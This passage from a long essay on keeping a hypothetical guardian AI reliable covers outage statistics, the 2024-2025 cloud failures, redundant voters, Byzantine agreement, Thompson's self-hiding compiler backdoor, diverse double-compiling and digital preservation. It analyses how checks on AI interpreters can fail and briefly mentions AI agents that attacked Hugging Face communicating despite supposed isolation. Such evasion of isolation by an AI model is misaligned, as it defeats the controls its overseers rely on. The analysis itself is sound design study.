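3. The system undoes whatever the first process had left half finished, so the backup starts from a clean state.
4. The backup tries the operation again. Circumstances have changed slightly, and the bug usually does not recur.

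Gray examined the error logs of one program, the spooler, from several dozen systems. Of 132 software faults, only one recurred when the backup retried the operation. The sample is small and comes from a mature program, and the logs contain only errors that the program detected, so they omit any wrong answers it wrote without noticing. Gray also cites a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running after 76 per cent of software faults, which is good but far below 131 out of 132.

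Retrying helps only if the second attempt differs from the first. Gray contrasts Tandem's method with lockstep, in which two processors execute the same instructions simultaneously. Lockstep keeps working if one processor fails, but both processors hit every bug together. The vote among repeated computations in *AGI and Lock-in* has the same weakness, since copies of a buggy program will agree on the wrong output.

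### Software becomes the main cause

Five years later, software had come to cause 62 per cent of reported outages and system operations 15 per cent, according to *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990). Hardware faults and hardware maintenance were no longer major causes, even after Gray allowed for failures that customers did not report.

Software's share of failures can grow without the software getting worse, because the other parts of the system become more reliable. If software had kept failing as often as it did in 1985, a fall of about 80 per cent in all other failures would have raised its share from 25 to 62 per cent.

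*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) cites a lower figure for software from Gray's later work, 55 per cent of failures. It also cites a later study of VAX computers in which, by 1993, system management caused slightly more than half of the failures, software about 20 per cent and hardware about 10 per cent. Whether people or software caused more failures depends on the system and on how failures are counted, but hardware was a minor cause in both records.

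### Internet services in 2003

Oppenheimer and colleagues studied three large internet services by reading the reports that their operations staff wrote about each problem. All three services ran at several distant sites and used redundancy to hide the failure of individual components. At a service they called Online, 296 component failures over seven months led to 40 failures that users could notice, about one in seven. At another, called Content, 205 component failures in three months led to 56, more than one in four. (They counted operators as components of the system.)

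Redundancy generally hid failures of hardware, software and the network, but it was much less effective against operators' mistakes. Operators made mistakes no more often than hardware or software failed, but a larger share of their mistakes got past the redundancy because they tended to involve configuration files that affect all or much of the service. Operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of the three services studied, and usually took much longer to repair than other failures. Most of the mistakes happened while staff were making routine changes such as replacing hardware or upgrading software.

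The third service, ReadMostly, changed less from day to day and had more spare machines. Network problems caused 76 per cent of its failures. Services seldom had spare network equipment within a site, and two supposedly redundant links out of a building might share one physical cable a short distance from it.

For 40 of Online's failures, the researchers judged which remedies could have prevented the failure or reduced its effects. Testing the live service more thoroughly would have helped with 26, and more redundancy with nine. They made these judgements in hindsight, about a service that already had a good deal of redundancy. They left out deliberate attacks because the services recorded break-ins inconsistently.

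In one incident, the staff lost their own database of problem reports. It had a copy on a second machine and was supposed to have another on tape. The tape backup had not run for a year and a half, but staff gave it low priority because nothing had stopped working and the second machine still held a copy. One night the main disk failed, and later that evening an operator who did not know about the failure wiped the second machine to reinstall it. Oppenheimer and colleagues point out that a system that hides failures can also hide how little margin of safety remains.

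In another incident, a software upgrade changed the format of a query that the mail system sent to a database. The queries failed, the program kept retrying them, and the load brought down every service that used the database. A single retry can get past a Heisenbug, but here constant retries spread the fault to healthy parts of the system.

### The outages of 2024 and 2025

Cloud services, which run programs for customers over the internet, have no standard evaluation of their reliability, according to *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025). NonStop Trends and Wins' *System Outages* (2025) attributes 45 to 55 per cent of current outages to software and 25 to 35 per cent to human error. But its author works for the company that now sells Tandem's line of machines, and even the lowest estimates for its five categories add up to 103 per cent. The best recent evidence is the operators' own accounts of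 their worst failures. These can't be used to calculate shares like Gray's, because operators rarely publish anything about the many days when a disk or a whole site failed and no customer noticed, but they describe in detail how a fault gets past redundancy.

**CrowdStrike, July 2024.** CrowdStrike sells security software. On 19 July it sent its Windows customers a file of new detection rules. One rule used a 21st field, but the program on the customers' machines supplied only 20. The program crashed when it tried to read the missing value, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too. The mismatch had existed for months, but no earlier rule had exposed it. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages but sent files of rules to everyone at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had crashed.

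The fault also kept many computers from downloading the corrected file, because they crashed every time they started. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. It took about ten days to get 99 per cent of the machines running again.

Google Cloud checks each request from a customer's program against rules on permissions and quotas, and copies of the checking program run in every region. On 29 May 2025, Google began adding a new kind of check, one region at a time, but no rule used the new code yet, so nothing went wrong. On 12 June, a rule with blank fields was added to the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so every copy of the checking program crashed, restarted, read the same rule and crashed again.

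Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the new check within about 40 minutes. In some large regions, however, the restarting programs overloaded a database by all using it at once, and recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Gray remarked in 1985 that a system faces its peak load just after a restart, because work has piled up while it was down.

Amazon's DynamoDB database has a list of network addresses that customers' programs use to find it. In Amazon Web Services' Virginia region, three copies of a program in separate groups of data centres kept this list up to date, and any of them could do the job alone. On the night of 19 October 2025, one copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote the current list with an old one, just as another copy was deleting old lists. This left the list empty. The database was still running, but programs could not find it,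 and the remaining inconsistent records prevented all three copies from correcting the mistake.

Engineers restored the list by hand after about two and a half hours, but the recovery caused more failures. The system that manages Amazon's servers tried to reconnect to so many of them at once that it stalled. Later, automatic health checks removed working machines from service because their network settings had not yet arrived, and engineers had to switch off the automatic failover. Most services took about 14 hours to recover. The original fault was a race between two copies of the program, so a single copy would not have had it.

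**Cloudflare, November 2025.** Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. Every five minutes it generates a file that helps its machines recognise automated visitors, and distributes it to its whole network. On 18 November, a change to the permissions on a database made entries in the file appear twice. The file then exceeded a limit of 200 entries in the program that handles traffic, and the program failed wherever the file arrived. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and the network recovered and failed again. Staff initially suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once they had stopped producing new files and distributed an old one.

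On 5 December, a change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability reached all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. It disrupted about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic for 25 minutes. Cloudflare had begun but not finished work on releasing such changes in stages.

The trend seems unlikely to reverse soon. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) describes data-centre operators as struggling with growing complexity and increasingly interdependent systems.

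None of the CrowdStrike, Google, Cloudflare and Amazon outages began with a broken part. In the first three, the systems that distribute data worked correctly and delivered the fault to every replica, so more replicas would only have meant more crashed machines. At Amazon, the interaction between redundant programs created the fault, and automatic recovery then prolonged the outage.

Gray estimated that a replica at a remote site would protect against the 75 per cent of failures not caused by software, because the remote site would have "different administrators, different hardware, and different environment". Cloud operators still have different hardware and surroundings at each site, but they administer all the sites through the same automated channels, so a bad change can now reach every continent before anyone notices it.

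### An outage and a fatal failure

All of these systems recovered, whereas the calculation for a guardian concerns failures that it cannot recover from. Recoverable failures are much less dangerous. If a Tandem system stopped every 3.8 years, which is Gray's figure after correcting for unreported failures, and each outage lasted 90 minutes, it would be down for about 24 minutes a year. A brief danger that arose at random once a century would coincide with an outage only about once in two million years.

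But someone who wanted to build a forbidden weapon would wait for an outage or try to cause one. Some outages would also remove the means of recovery, as the CrowdStrike fault did on each machine it hit. Google's public status page ran on the affected systems, and the first notice of the outage appeared there about an hour late. In all four cases, people who did not depend on the failed machinery did the repairs. A guardian with lasting control of the world's security might have no such people to repair it.

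Changes are the main problem over long periods. Suppose a guardian accepts only one change to its shared software each year. For it to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years, each change must have less than a one in a hundred million chance of disabling every replica beyond repair. Confirming that from experience would take about 300 million changes in a row without such a failure.

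### Would an AI make a better operator?

People caused the largest share of Tandem's failures in 1985. Gray thought nobody could hope for better administrators than Tandem's customers already had, and that the remedy was to simplify systems and reduce human intervention. An AI that never tires or mistypes might help with that, but eliminating administrative mistakes would not have prevented most failures. If Tandem's customers had made none, the average time between failures would have increased by about 70 per cent. That is a bigger gain than perfect hardware would have brought, but the system would still have stopped every couple of decades.

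The recent outages give this hope mixed support. People wrote the faulty code in all four cases, and a capable AI might well have noticed that one program supplied 20 fields while a rule used a 21st. Cloudflare's staff also lost time because they thought they were under attack. But Amazon had already automated its address updates, as Gray recommended, and nobody typed a wrong command that night. Automatic systems also caused the later damage, when servers tried to reconnect all at once and health checks removed working machines.

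Replacing many operators with one AI also makes mistakes at different sites less independent. Tandem's customers each had their own administrators, who made a critical mistake about once in 31 years per system. If five sites had administrators like these, and their mistakes were independent and each stopped a site for a day, all five sites would be down together about once in 10¹⁷ years. Now suppose that copies of one AI run the sites and make a critical mistake at each site only once in 10,000 years, but that one mistake in a hundred affects every site. By the beta-factor model, all five sites would go down together about once in a million years. Total outages would be about 100 billion times as frequent, even though the AI makes critical mistakes at each site less than 1/300 as often as the administrators.

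The comparison is exaggerated, because real administrators are not independent either. They read the same manuals and install the same updates. But it still suggests that a guardian should have separate operators at different sites, preferably of different kinds, and no command that reaches all of them at once.

Engineers already have a partial remedy, which is to try each change at one site before it goes to the others. Google did this with its new check, but the fault went undetected because nothing triggered it during the trial. A trial finds only the faults that are triggered while it lasts. A fault triggered by conditions that arise about once a century has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a one-year trial, and it is then present at every site when those conditions arise.

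Longer trials would catch more faults, but they would also delay the changes that matter most to a protective system. CrowdStrike sent its rules to everyone at once to protect customers quickly from new attacks. Cloudflare refreshed its file every few minutes because attackers change their methods, and its December change was an urgent defence against a known vulnerability. A guardian that faced intelligent opponents would be under the same pressure to send a fix to all its replicas at once.

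## Who checks the checker?

Checking systems caused or prolonged several of the outages of 2024 and 2025. A redundant system needs a checker to compare its replicas and act on the result, and the checker can fail too.

### One voter or three

Engineers call a vote among three modules triple modular redundancy. If each module works with probability *R*, independently of the others, at least two of them work with probability 3*R*² − 2*R*³. The voter has to work too, so the whole arrangement works with probability

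*R*ᵥ(3*R*² − 2*R*³),

where *R*ᵥ is the voter's reliability. If *R* is 0.99, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. A voter that fails 0.1 per cent of the time raises the total to about 0.13 per cent. More than three quarters of the failures then come from the voter, and extra modules can't remove them. A voter that failed 1 per cent of the time would cancel the benefit altogether, since a single module without a voter does just as well.

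In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) replaced the single voter with three. Each voter feeds one of the three modules in the next stage, so a voter's error has the same effect as a failure of the module it feeds, and the next vote corrects it. With the same figures, a stage fails about 0.036 per cent of the time, almost as rarely as with a perfect voter.

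They wanted computers for space and military use to run without maintenance, and they asked how many modules to divide such a machine into. Their example is a computer with a 37 per cent chance of completing its task without redundancy. The table shows the results of their formula for this computer.

| Modules | Chance of success with perfect voters | Chance of success if each voter fails 0.1% of the time |
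|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 77% | 77% |
| 67 | 96% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9997% | 5% |

Three copies of the whole computer with a vote at the end do worse than one computer, because each copy is more likely to fail than to work. Dividing the computer into smaller modules and voting on each one helps until a module fails about as often as its voter, which happens here at 1,000 modules. The machine is then six times its original size, and half of it consists of voters. If the designer divides it further, the voters fail more often than they correct failures.

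A part that serves every module is harder to protect. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a generator that sends timing pulses to the whole computer. Three generators without voters can each drive one copy of every module, but when one generator fails, every module loses a copy at once. They found that over long periods a single generator is more reliable than three arranged this way.

Replicated voters work between stages, but the last stage has to end in a single action, such as one valve opening or one person reading the answer. Von Neumann met this limit when a machine had to send its answer on a single line. Three voters could control three motors on one shaft, so that two motors overpower a faulty third. The shaft is then a single point of failure, but this is still an improvement because a shaft is much simpler than a computer. A guardian AI also has to end with a single decision to allow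 or forbid a new technology, which is more complicated than a shaft.

### When a checker may lie

Three voters agree only if they receive the same votes. A faulty module can send 1 to one voter and 0 to another. Connecting all the voters to one wire does not solve this, because one voter may read a weak signal as 0 while another reads it as 1.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the difficulty as a problem faced by an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and some officers, perhaps including the commander, are traitors who may say anything to anyone. The officers need a procedure which ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

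With three officers, one traitor is enough to make this impossible.

1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because his commander is loyal.
2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so he must attack again.
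3. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order that he received directly, so he retreats. The two loyal lieutenants do different things.

It takes more than 3*f* participants to tolerate *f* faulty ones. Until Pease, Shostak and Lamport published *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* in 1980, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a faulty one. If a procedure worked with 3*f* participants, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of *f* of them. A single traitor would then control only *f* participants, so the procedure would let three generals agree despite a traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also proved that agreeing on a time of attack only to within ten minutes needs just as many loyal generals.

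Four officers can cope with one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each obeys the majority of the three reports. If a lieutenant is lying, the other two reports outvote his. If the commander is lying, all three lieutenants hold the same three reports and reach the same decision.

The amount of communication needed rises quickly with the number of traitors. Any procedure that tolerates *f* traitors may need *f* + 1 rounds of messages. With 31 participants and ten traitors, the general version of the method above can require up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ messages. Lamport and colleagues expected that combining messages would reduce this number, though not to a small one.

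Three officers can cope with one traitor if nobody can forge a loyal officer's signature or alter what he signed without detection. If the commander signs contradictory orders, the lieutenants see both signatures when they exchange the orders. They then know he is a traitor and apply the same fixed rule for choosing an order. With such signatures, agreement on an order is possible with any number of traitors. A majority vote on results still needs more correct participants than faulty ones, so tolerating *f* faulty participants takes at least 2*f* + 1 in total, the number that Pease and colleagues give for systems with signatures.

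A signature is a piece of data, so a faulty processor could produce the right one by accident. Designers can make that chance as small as they like by using longer signatures. Against a deliberate attacker, security depends on cryptography and on each replica keeping its own key secret. If all the replicas run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may obtain every key. Every replica would then count as faulty, so adding more could not bring the total above 3*f* or 2*f*.

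To notice that a message is missing, participants in these procedures must also know the longest delay a message can have and keep their clocks nearly in step. Lamport and colleagues point out that keeping clocks in step when some are faulty is as hard as the generals' problem. If an institution had sites in different solar systems, four light-years apart, a decision that tolerated five faulty sites would take six rounds, or at least 24 years.

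Processors can agree perfectly on a false value. If a radar reports a missile that is not there, the agreement procedure guarantees only that every processor uses the same false report. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several radars and a procedure to ensure that all the processors use the same set of readings.

### What a checksum depends on

A checksum identifies a damaged copy without a majority vote, but it still relies on a stored value and on a program that recomputes the checksum and compares the two. Random damage to the stored value makes a good copy look bad, which wastes that copy but does little harm if others remain. Damage to the comparing program is more serious. If the program reports a match every time, it approves damaged copies with no sign of a fault.

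If the program that audits Gray's pair of disks each day stopped detecting damage, the expected lifetime of the data would fall from about 160 years to less than two. An owner can guard against this by deliberately damaging a spare copy from time to time and seeing whether the program raises an alarm. This test will catch a program that has stopped working, but not one designed to pass it.

An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the checksum stored beside it. A signed checksum prevents that, but it proves only that the key's owner approved the file. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. The counterfeit added malicious code to whatever the developers built. According to Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the security company FireEye estimated that more than 4,000 apps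 contained the code, including many legitimate products that had entered Apple's app store. Comparing the finished apps with their checksums would not have revealed the code, because it was added before there was an app to check.

### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Xcode contains a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine executes. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to corrupt a compiler without leaving any trace in its source code. His target was the program that checks passwords when users log in.

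1. He changed the compiler's source code so that whenever it translated the login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this. He therefore added another change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself.
3. He translated this source with a clean compiler and installed the result as the official one.
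4. He deleted both changes from the source. The installed compiler put them back each time somebody used it to build a new compiler.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but the login program still accepts the secret password. Thompson gave a harmless example of the same effect. A programmer can write into a compiler's source that a certain symbol has the code 11, build the compiler, and then replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself. The compiler still translates the symbol correctly, although the number no longer appears in its source.

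Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects someone who uses untrusted code. He added that he could have corrupted an assembler, a loader or the instructions built into the hardware, and that corruption gets harder to find at lower levels.

Thompson did carry out the attack, though Wheeler reports that the corrupted compiler was never released outside. Because of a mistake that a more careful attacker would have avoided, the compiler grew by one byte every time it rebuilt itself. The users noticed this and experimented until they broke the part that copied itself. Thompson was not sure that they ever understood what they had found.

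If the same corrupted compiler built the software for all of a guardian AI's replicas, the AI would pass every check described so far. The replicas would agree, their checksums would match, and reviewers would find nothing wrong in the source code.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler's 2009 dissertation develops a test for such a compiler from a suggestion by Henry Spencer. Suppose the owner has a suspect compiler and its supposed source code, and the supplier built the compiler by having it compile its own source. The owner also needs a different compiler, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler.

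1. The owner translates the suspect compiler's source with the trusted compiler. The result will differ from the suspect, because different compilers choose different machine instructions, but it should behave as the source specifies.
2. The owner uses this result to translate the same source again.
3. The owner compares the new result with the suspect, bit by bit.

If the suspect has not been tampered with, the two must be identical, because both are translations of the same source by programs that follow the same rules. If the suspect contains a hidden change that reproduces itself, the new result will lack it, so the two will differ. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers. It exposed a deliberate Thompson-style attack in one and confirmed that the widely used GCC compiler matched its source.

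The test still requires that the compiler being tested produce the same output each time it receives the same input, that the trusted compiler be able to translate its source, and that the program comparing the results be trustworthy. The trusted compiler may contain errors, or even malicious code, as long as they do not affect this particular translation. Someone also has to read the source, because the test shows only that the source and the program correspond. As an example of something the test would miss, Wheeler cites a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which by default inserted code that reported on the programs it built.

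Checking a compiler with a second one makes an attack much harder, because the attacker must corrupt both in matching ways, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack has happened. But the strength of the check depends on how different the compilers are. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building an operating system, rebuilt it on three versions of Linux and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, since all three systems had used versions of GCC and shared other components. The developers later repeated the test with another compiler. Independently written programs that turn out to share mistakes have the same problem.

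In a mailing-list exchange about Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Gadi Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until "you take something on blind faith". Wheeler replied that one can count the lower layers as part of the compiler and test them too. This works for software, but he accepts that the equivalent test for hardware is fundamentally harder, because chips are harder to compare than files. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor whose hidden part could be as small as a single logic gate. New X-ray methods may eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its plan.

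The method also fits an AI model less well than a compiler. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training program. Rebuilding the model would mean repeating the training with exactly the same result, on processors that sometimes make undetected errors. Even if the rebuilt weights matched, nobody could tell how the model would behave by reading its training data.

### Copying the copy managers

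Sandberg and Armstrong proposed several independent copy managers, each of which detects and replaces lost copies in its own set. A higher system replaces any manager that fails, together with its copies. Higher systems can fail too, so they need replicas and managers of their own. This produces a tree whose height grows very slowly, and the number of managers increases in proportion to the logarithm of time.

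Suppose that in each period a manager has a 1 per cent chance of destroying all the copies it manages, and each copy has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing by itself. One manager with twelve copies loses them all about once in 100 periods, and nearly all of that risk comes from the manager. Four independent managers with three copies each lose all twelve in the same period only about once in 70 million periods. The tree protects against independent mistakes by managers as well as copying protects files.

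The system that replaces the managers is now the weak point. If it can erase every branch by mistake, the whole tree's chance of failure is at least the chance of that mistake. Several top-level systems could share the task, but they would have to agree on which branches were bad, so they would face the generals' problem again. It might be better to let the branches repair one another and give none of them the power to delete copies elsewhere.

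If one in a thousand of a manager's mistakes comes from a defect that all four managers share, everything is lost about once in 100,000 periods, nearly 700 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. As with copies, adding branches past some number no longer helps.

### A voter small enough to prove correct

A voter with three one-bit inputs has only eight possible input combinations, so its designer can check them all. A voter for longer numbers is a row of these voters, one for each bit. Majority voting is therefore simple enough that we can believe a voter has no design mistakes. Physical voters will still break sometimes, but replicating them handles that.

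Wheeler's dissertation gives an example of how to check a more complicated checker. He used an automated program to prove that double compiling works, printed every step of the proof, and had a different program verify it. Verifying a proof is mechanical even when finding it is hard, so the part that others have to trust can be small. The method can then be defeated only by making one of the proof's assumptions false.

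Informal arguments are much weaker. Lamport and colleagues wrote that they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong than procedures for reaching agreement. They had seen plausible "proofs" of false results. A guardian's designers would therefore need formal proofs for both the vote itself and the procedures replicas use to exchange votes, which are far more complicated than the vote's eight combinations of bits.

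A simple voter also requires correct answers to be identical, bit for bit. Two copies of a file meet this requirement, but two AI systems that advise against a new technology in different words do not. Another program has to decide whether their answers mean the same thing, and no one knows how to prove that program correct. A provable voter therefore reduces the single point of failure to something small for stored data, but for judgements it moves the weak point to the program that turns them into votes.

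### Interpreters who must agree

A guardian could compare interpretations instead of bits. Several interpreters, each an AI system or a person, would separately decide what the stored instructions require in a given case, and the guardian would act only once they had settled any disagreement. Suppose there are three interpreters, and each decides wrongly 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

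| Rule | Acts when it should not | Fails to act when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Any one interpreter can order the action | 3% | 1 in a million |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 1 in a million | 3% |

Requiring all three to agree makes one kind of mistake very rare and the other three times as common as with a single interpreter. If all three share a tenth of their wrong decisions, the chance of the rare mistake rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A unanimous vote is therefore most reassuring when the interpreters differ in how they were trained and who controls them.

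Discussion can let one interpreter point out something the others missed. It can also spread a mistake or a deception, so each interpreter should record its answer before hearing the others'. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages even though they were supposedly isolated.

The interpreters also need a rule for what happens when they can't agree in time. In the generals' procedure, a lieutenant who receives no order retreats, so a traitorous commander can force a retreat by staying silent. If a guardian does nothing when its interpreters disagree, anyone who can confuse one of them may be able to switch off its protection. If it acts by default, the same person can make it act. Designers could reduce both dangers by requiring unanimity for irreversible actions and letting any one interpreter raise an alarm or order a pause. Someone would still have to decide beforehand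 which actions belong in which group, and a mistake in that decision would affect all the interpreters at once.

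## Can the bits survive while their meaning is lost?

A guardian's interpreters can compare their readings of the stored instructions only if they can still understand them. Archivists treat keeping data understandable as a separate problem from keeping it undamaged. An archive can preserve every bit of a file, and confirm this with a checksum, even after everyone who could understand the file has died.

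Ancient Egyptian writing survived after people had forgotten how to read it. Scribes stopped using hieroglyphs in the fourth century AD and a second script, demotic, in the fifth. Many inscriptions remained in good condition, but for more than 13 centuries nobody could understand them. In 1799, French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone, which has the same royal decree in hieroglyphic, demotic and Greek. The stone helped because scholars still knew Greek, whereas more copies of the hieroglyphic text alone would not have helped. *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information* (Rothenberg 1999) includes a photograph of a replica of the stone among disks and tapes that had become unreadable in less than a hundredth of the stone's age.

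### What an archive has to keep

The main standard for digital archives is the Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS, ISO 14721). The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS) wrote it because space agencies hold large amounts of data that they can never collect again. The third edition came out in March 2025. An earlier draft of that edition, published for comment as CCSDS (2020), defines information as data combined with whatever a reader needs to interpret them.

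- Representation information is whatever someone needs in order to turn the bits into something meaningful. It includes the file's format, the meaning and units of the numbers, the language of the text, and sometimes software.
- The designated community is the group of people who should be able to understand the information. The archive chooses this group.
- The knowledge base is what the members of that community already know.

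An archive succeeds if its designated community can understand the information without special resources that are not widely available. In the draft, those resources include "named individuals", so if only the engineer who designed a file can understand it, the file does not meet this standard.

Representation information is itself information, so it needs its own representation information. CCSDS gives the example of a table saved as a CSV file, a plain-text format with commas between the values.

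1. To read the table, someone needs the specification of the CSV format.
2. That specification allows the text to be in ASCII, a code that assigns a number to each character, but does not include the code. The archive therefore needs the ASCII standard too.
3. If the archive keeps the ASCII standard as an ASCII file, only people who already know the code can read it. A paper copy avoids this.
4. The paper copy is in English, so readers who don't know English need a dictionary and a grammar, in a form that they can understand.

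The regress stops when it reaches something the designated community already understands, and at present it often stops early. RODA's *Representation Information* points out that labelling a file as a JPEG image is enough for today's readers, because they all know what a JPEG is and have programs that open it.

No file can avoid the regress by explaining itself. Rothenberg shows this with a string of eight bits, 00010101, which has many possible readings.

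| How the reader interprets 00010101 | Result |
|---|---|
| A whole number | 21 |
| A letter, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on | U |
| A number with a binary point in the middle | 1.3125 |
| Eight answers to yes-or-no questions | no, no, no, yes, no, yes, no, yes |

An author might start the file with a key to help readers decode it. In Rothenberg's example, the first four bits are 0111, or 7, to show that each character after them uses seven bits. But a reader who does not know that the key is four bits long might read the first five bits, 01111, and conclude that each character uses fifteen. A second key that gave the length of the first would have the same problem. Rothenberg accepted that trial and error might decode a simple text, but not a file with a complicated structure, so somebody has to supply an explanation that people can read without knowing the code.

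The regress therefore ends in what people know, which is outside the archive and changes over time. CCSDS warns that the meaning of everyday language can shift considerably over long periods, and that jargon and "apparently widely understood terms may be short-lived". An archive has to keep monitoring what its community knows and add explanations as old knowledge disappears. Checksums can protect these explanations as well as the data, but they can't detect a change in what readers know.

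Choosing the community is also difficult. Underdown and Talboom, who work at the UK's National Archives, note that the model does not specify how an archive should choose. They quote Rhianon Bettivia, who interviewed people who wrote the standard and concluded that the community "must be someone, whether real or not, and it cannot be everybody". Writing for everybody would require an impossible amount of explanation. A guardian's designated community would be whoever had to apply its instructions in a million years, and nobody can find out what they will know.

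### A warning and a famous rescue

In the *Scientific American* article *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Documents*, Rothenberg (1995) imagined his grandchildren finding a CD in his attic in 2045, with a letter saying that the disk held the key to his fortune. They could read the letter at once, but to read the disk they would need a working drive, the program that had created the document, the operating system that ran the program, and a computer that ran the operating system. He estimated that any given storage format becomes obsolete within about five years.

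Rothenberg said he had little proof of actual losses. The best-known case was the 1960 United States census, whose tapes became obsolete faster than expected. Staff copied most of the data to newer tapes, and the original returns were on microfilm, so it seems nothing irreplaceable was lost. A congressional report in 1990 listed other possible losses, including a file on American casualties, prisoners and missing soldiers in Vietnam. Rothenberg suggested that undisputed cases were rare because people rescue the documents they recognise as important, and may not realise for a long time that others mattered. This is plausible, but it makes the size of the problem very hard to measure.

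The BBC Domesday Project became the standard example of the danger. In 1986, for the 900th anniversary of William the Conqueror's survey of England, the BBC published a new survey of Britain on two videodiscs, with contributions from more than a million people. The discs needed a special Philips player connected to one of two models of school computer, and a complete system cost around £4,000, so few people bought one. By 2002 the player and computers were long obsolete, and the broadcaster Loyd Grossman cited the discs at the House of Commons as a record in danger of being lost.

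Ariadne's *Domesday Redux*, written by three of the people who rescued the material, describes a closer call than the popular story suggests. The system that the BBC had given to the Keeper of the Public Records in 1986 still worked, as did one in storage at the University of Brighton. Adrian Pearce, a software developer, connected the Brighton system to a modern computer. Some files took over 50 hours to copy, and the strain destroyed the old machine's main circuit board, which he replaced. He recovered more than 300 megabytes of data but had no technical documentation.

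Working out what the data meant took much longer than copying them. Pearce studied the raw numbers in what the article calls "an enormous hexadecimal crossword". He used his experience of the original system, textbooks of the period, and guesses about how he would have solved the same problems in 1986. The map references were particularly difficult because the discs used British, Irish and French grids, and some British and Irish references were identical but referred to different places. Even a perfect copy of such a reference does not identify a place unless the reader knows which grid it belongs to.

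The new version took sixteen months, and the rescuers report no loss of data from the disc with the schools' material. The new version's pictures are better than the originals because the team went back to the master videotapes, the earliest of which were in the loft of the project's former head. But the discs had already failed by the archivists' criterion, because understanding them required a surviving machine, one man's skill and familiarity with the system, and a search algorithm that its inventor happened to have republished recently. The rescuers say their project is not a suitable model for routine preservation.

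### Converting the file or imitating the machine

Archivists have two main ways to keep a file readable when its format is becoming obsolete. One is to convert the file to a newer format. This is a kind of migration, a term that also covers copying the same bits to a new disk. The other is emulation, in which a program imitates the old computer so that the original software can open the original file.

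Conversion gives readers a file that works with ordinary current software, but it can change the content. Rothenberg's examples include word processors that move or delete captions, and a spreadsheet that loses the formulas connecting its cells when it is converted to a plain table. If the archive then discards the original, nobody can tell what is missing. Later conversions start from the damaged version and can damage it further.

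A checksum doesn't protect against content lost in conversion. Even a successful conversion changes the bits, so the old checksum no longer matches, and the archive computes a new one from the converted file. If the conversion dropped a footnote, the new checksum will match the version without it, and every replica will lack it too. CCSDS suggests checking that chosen properties of the content have survived, but describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient.

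These errors would add up over a guardian's lifetime, as mistaken software changes would. If a text is converted every five years for a million years, it has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its meaning only if each conversion has less than about a one in 20 million chance of changing that meaning. An archive that also keeps the original can go back to it after discovering a mistake, as long as somebody can still read the original format.

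Rothenberg preferred emulation because it leaves the file untouched. He hoped that future computers would generate emulators from saved specifications of old hardware, and by 1999 hobbyists were already writing emulators by hand for old video games. To read the Domesday discs, researchers at the Universities of Michigan and Leeds wrote software that imitated both the old computer and the videodisc player, in a joint project called CAMiLEON. The University of Michigan School of Information reported that the data were accessible again. Paul Wheatley, the project's manager, told The Independent that emulation could work even for very complex material, but that time was short.

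The drawback is that an archive has to keep software working, which CCSDS considers harder than preserving documents. A program depends on an operating system, other programs and particular devices, and a change to any of them may make it stop or give wrong results. An emulator is also a program, and it will become obsolete when the computers that run it do. The archive must then rewrite it or write a second emulator to run the first. A faulty emulator can misread a file whose bits are perfect, and the best test is to compare the emulator with the original machine while one still runs. According to the Centre for Computing History's *The BBC Domesday System*, very few Domesday players still work, and the discs have begun to deteriorate.

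Emulation also reproduces only what the original machine did. A flawless emulator in the year 5000 would show the Domesday text as it looked in 1986, in its original English.

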